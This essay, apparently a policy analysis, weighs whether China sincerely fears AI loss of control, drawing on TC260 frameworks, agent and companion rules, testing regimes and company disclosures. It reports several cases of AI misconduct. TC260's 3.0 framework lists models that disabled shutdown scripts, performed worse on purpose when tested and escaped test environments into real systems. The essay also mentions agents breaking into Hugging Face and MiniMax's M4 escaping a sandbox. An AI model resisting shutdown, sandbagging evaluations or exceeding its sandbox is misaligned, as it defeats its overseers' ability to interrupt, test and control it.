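China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, writes the AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. In the first version, from September 2024, the committee said it could not rule out that future AI would obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. In the September 2025 revision, it added that AI might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The committee also made preventing loss of control one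 of the framework's principles. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance, China Daily reported.

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that TC260 also acknowledges that AI could help people build weapons of mass destruction and wants agreed guidelines for catastrophic risks. Most of the practical advice is more ordinary. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts more than 30 measures in the 2025 version, such as being able to restore an earlier version of a model and logging what a system does. These measures help when an AI misbehaves, whatever the reason.

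The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026), could describe things that had already happened. It mentions models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, models that deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, and models that broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. The last example sounds like the break-in at Hugging Face. The framework says such behaviour raises new doubts about whether people can interrupt AI and whether safety tests work.

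The document's priorities are less clear elsewhere. One sentence gives development and security equal weight but also calls AI innovation the "first priority". The document also classes foreign export controls as an inherent safety risk of AI, alongside faulty chips and insecure software.

Companies don't have to follow these frameworks. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches law at the China University of Political Science and Law, says the third version is not mandatory but "serves as a benchmark" that regulators may use. The Carnegie Endowment thought the second version might preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Until that happens, the frameworks are closer to the speech in the example than to the costly rule. They are somewhat better evidence than a speech because they contain instructions for engineers, which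 a document meant only for diplomats would hardly need. But TC260 prints the third version in Chinese and English in one volume, so it clearly wants foreigners to read it too.

### Agents, companions and the courts

In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. Developers must get better at detecting improper behaviour, stepping in, blocking it and recovering from it, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. That phrase could cover an agent that deletes a company's files as well as one that escapes its operators' control, but of all these measures, the guidelines still come closest to telling companies what to do about losing control of AI.

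Guidelines rank below laws and regulations in China. A developer that ignored these guidelines would mainly risk annoying a regulator whose approval it needs to launch its next model, which is a real risk but hard to measure.

Insecure software was probably the immediate cause of official interest in agents. After the open-source agent OpenClaw spread through China, several agencies issued warnings and officials assessed the cloud platforms that offered it, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. At about the same time, TC260 set up an AI safety working group. The group's chair, Zhou Bowen, wants safety to advance as fast as AI capability, and its vice-chairs include people from the national cyber emergency centre and a police research institute. At the first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance".

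TC260 has since published a 90-page report on agents that describes 11 threats and proposes eight standards, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. In May the working group gathered more than 350 people from over 200 organisations to discuss 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). This much work suggests that officials want to do more than mention safety in speeches. But China usually prepares cybersecurity rules this way, so the work is only weak evidence that officials fear a machine that seeks power.

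The government has been much firmer about AI companions, the chatbots that act as friends or lovers. Its 2026 rules forbid companies from offering minors a virtual partner or family member. Providers must carry out a security assessment when they launch a service, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. They must also send users a reminder after two hours of continuous use and may not make it hard for them to leave, according to a commentary from the University of Cologne. The drafters dropped some requirements that companies would have struggled to meet, but companies still spend money and lose customers by complying with the rest.

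These rules show that Beijing will place burdens on AI companies when it is worried enough about a danger. No binding Chinese rule yet requires developers to make a similar assessment of whether their models resist being shut down. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the AI clause in the amended Cybersecurity Law gives developers no new binding duties.

In the illustrative example, suppose that 70 per cent of sincere governments and 40 per cent of insincere ones would issue guidelines like those on agents. The guidelines would then raise the observer's belief from 40 to 54 per cent, and the absence of a costly binding rule would lower it to 39 per cent. Different numbers would change the result, but non-binding rules alone cannot do much to persuade a sceptic.

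Courts may put more pressure on companies than the guidelines do. In a recent opinion on AI cases, the Supreme People's Court said that the provider of a software-based AI service is liable for harm only if it is at fault. According to the official commentary, though, the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developer and provider owe to users. Yablonskaya (2026) reports in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that the standard is even stricter for robots and other physical AI. A company that deploys an agent without a way to stop it could therefore have to pay for the damage. This gives companies a reason to control agents in everyday use, but a lawsuit after the event offers little protection against a catastrophe.

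### Who tests models, and for what

Chinese rules already require testing before a model reaches the public, while the United States has no general requirement to do so. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, discusses the Chinese requirement in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, and has argued in *Time* magazine that China takes AI safety seriously. But breaches of "core socialist values" come first among the risks that Chinese companies must test for, so most of this testing belongs with the rule on political content in the example.

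The requirement also covers only services for the public, so it doesn't address dangers that arise before release. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during an internal experiment. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group told DigiChina that China concentrates on the safety of applications and "imposes modest requirements on foundation models", the general models that developers use to build those applications.

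Testing for more extreme dangers is mostly voluntary. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how CAICT, a state-linked academy, invites companies to register for its safety assessments. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a state-led benchmark being built in July deals with concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations. Another state-backed testing body has widened its benchmark to include frontier risks and agents.

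Paul Triolo, writing with Graylin and colleagues, considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the best-equipped institution in China to test frontier models. He found little public evidence that it has any legal power to see a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek before release, or that its findings affect regulators' decisions. The laboratory also trains its own models, so it would be testing its competitors' models.

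The Carnegie Endowment found that the China AI Safety and Development Association mainly represents China abroad, so it does not fill this gap. In an essay reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Elmgren, Singer and Guest asked whether the association was "mostly talk" but thought it might still be the "kernel of important things to come". Triolo is more hopeful. He thinks foreigners were wrong to look for a single Chinese safety institute, because Beijing usually spreads such work among many organisations. That approach may well produce good research, but it leaves no independent body that can tell a company to hold back a dangerous model.

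### What companies disclose and spend

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, looked for published safety tests of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found results it could match to a particular model for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The results were available by launch day for only nine models. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

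The figures measure openness better than testing. Companies may test models in private, and they must test them for the regulator before a public launch. The count also goes back to 2021, when models were far weaker and there was less to test for. Still, the companies on the list include the makers of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, and a foreign government can't rely on tests it hasn't seen to judge whether such models are safe.

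Private testing doesn't seem to make up the difference, judging by what Graylin heard in Shanghai. He reports that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with government rules, which they already find burdensome, and give little priority to loss of control. Several people told him that a shortage of chips makes companies cut corners on safety. That is plausible, but people who want more American chips would have a reason to say it.

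Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May that safeguards against misuse were improving in the frontier models it monitors, while the models' safety against loss of control "stagnates". Companies have reason to put misuse first, since hackers and fraudsters already use their products.

Nobody has published a reliable total for what China spends on AI safety research. Concordia AI counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), though comparing two single months gives only a rough measure of growth. Most of the research groups are at universities, and available donation figures don't show how much reaches independent researchers. Zhipu, by contrast, told investors what share of its September fundraising would go to recursive self-improvement.

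AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reported that ByteDance created an "Alignment & Preparedness" team in October and began looking for 10 researchers around the world. The company promised a long-term investment. Ten researchers is a small number for a company of ByteDance's size, but hiring them costs more than signing a pledge, which 17 Chinese companies did in December 2024.

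Some developers have also begun to hold back parts of their models. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages. In early December, DeepSeek published a policy with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax then restricted some abilities of its new M4 model, according to the *Global Times* article *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026). During tests and training, M4 had broken modern encryption schemes, escaped from a sandbox and shown that it could attack MiniMax's own systems.

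Of the safety measures Chinese companies have taken, these restrictions do the most harm to their business, because the companies win users abroad through open release. MiniMax will still give the restricted abilities to a few approved research institutions, all in China. Most Chinese users face the same restrictions as foreigners, which suggests that MiniMax is worried about misuse, but the exception for domestic institutions would also suit a government that wanted to keep an advantage.

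### Reasons to believe Beijing

The best evidence that officials are sincere is what they wrote for people at home before they had much to gain from it abroad. TC260 warned that AI could compete with humans for control in September 2024, months before DeepSeek became famous and two years before Washington and Beijing agreed on a safety channel. It has made the warning more specific in each version. TC260 has released a version every September, so the summit between Xi and Trump doesn't explain why the third came out ten days before they were due to meet. Xi's closed-door warning to the Politburo in January 2026 is also evidence of sincerity.

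After two years, China's stated concern about loss of control has produced no binding rule of its own, which needs explaining if the concern is sincere. The companion rules show that the government can act, and Xi asked for laws, monitoring and emergency systems in April 2025. Part of the reason is that measuring whether a model would resist shutdown is harder than counting users. A CAICT report suggests another reason. It ranks loss of control as "medium-low priority", below data leaks from chatbots in some industries, because the harm would be very severe but seems unlikely soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. A government can sincerely hold that view and still do little, but the view has become harder to defend now that TC260 lists models that have already disabled shutdown scripts and broken into real systems.

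In *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, Kendra Schaefer offers a different explanation for China's recent caution. She describes AI as a decade-long contest in which Beijing cares most about which technology poorer countries depend on, who makes the rules and whose industries use AI best. On that view, tighter rules and slower releases make sense because a lead of a few months matters little. If she is right, Beijing gives up less by being cautious than it appears to Americans, so its caution is weaker evidence of fear.

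### Reasons to doubt it

The first reason for scepticism is that companies must obey rules about political content and children, but loss of control is covered only by a non-binding principle and guideline, and by an association whose work is mostly travel. This fits what Graylin heard about how regulators use the word "safety". The China Media Project argues that foreigners should judge China's many rules and promises by observable results, and says these are poor for Chinese open models, because their safeguards are hard to protect. *Red Lines* (2026), an American study of the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable open models.

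Beijing also has a diplomatic reason to talk about AI safety. Graylin says sceptics see each opening China offers as requiring little of Beijing but being consequential for Washington. He thinks they are right about the motive, but he would still accept some of the offers if both sides could check them. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a former American official recalls that Beijing was at first unreceptive to talks on AI safety but later saw little downside in them.

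This case doesn't explain the technical detail well. A government that wanted only praise would not need its standards committee to describe how a model hides its abilities from testers, or to ask Chinese developers for ways to interrupt an agent. A government can also want domestic control and still fear losing control of AI. A party that insists on supervising every newspaper and chatbot has more reason than most governments to dislike an AI system that nobody supervises. If Beijing cares only about its own power, as sceptics say, that motive should make it take the danger seriously once it believes the danger is real.

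A Chinese diplomat, Sun Xiaobo, told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up its research on a broader AI law. The sceptics will have trouble explaining that law if it makes companies test their models for loss of control, including models they use only internally, and lets someone stop a model that fails. Tse will have just as much trouble if the law covers content, children and data but leaves out these requirements.
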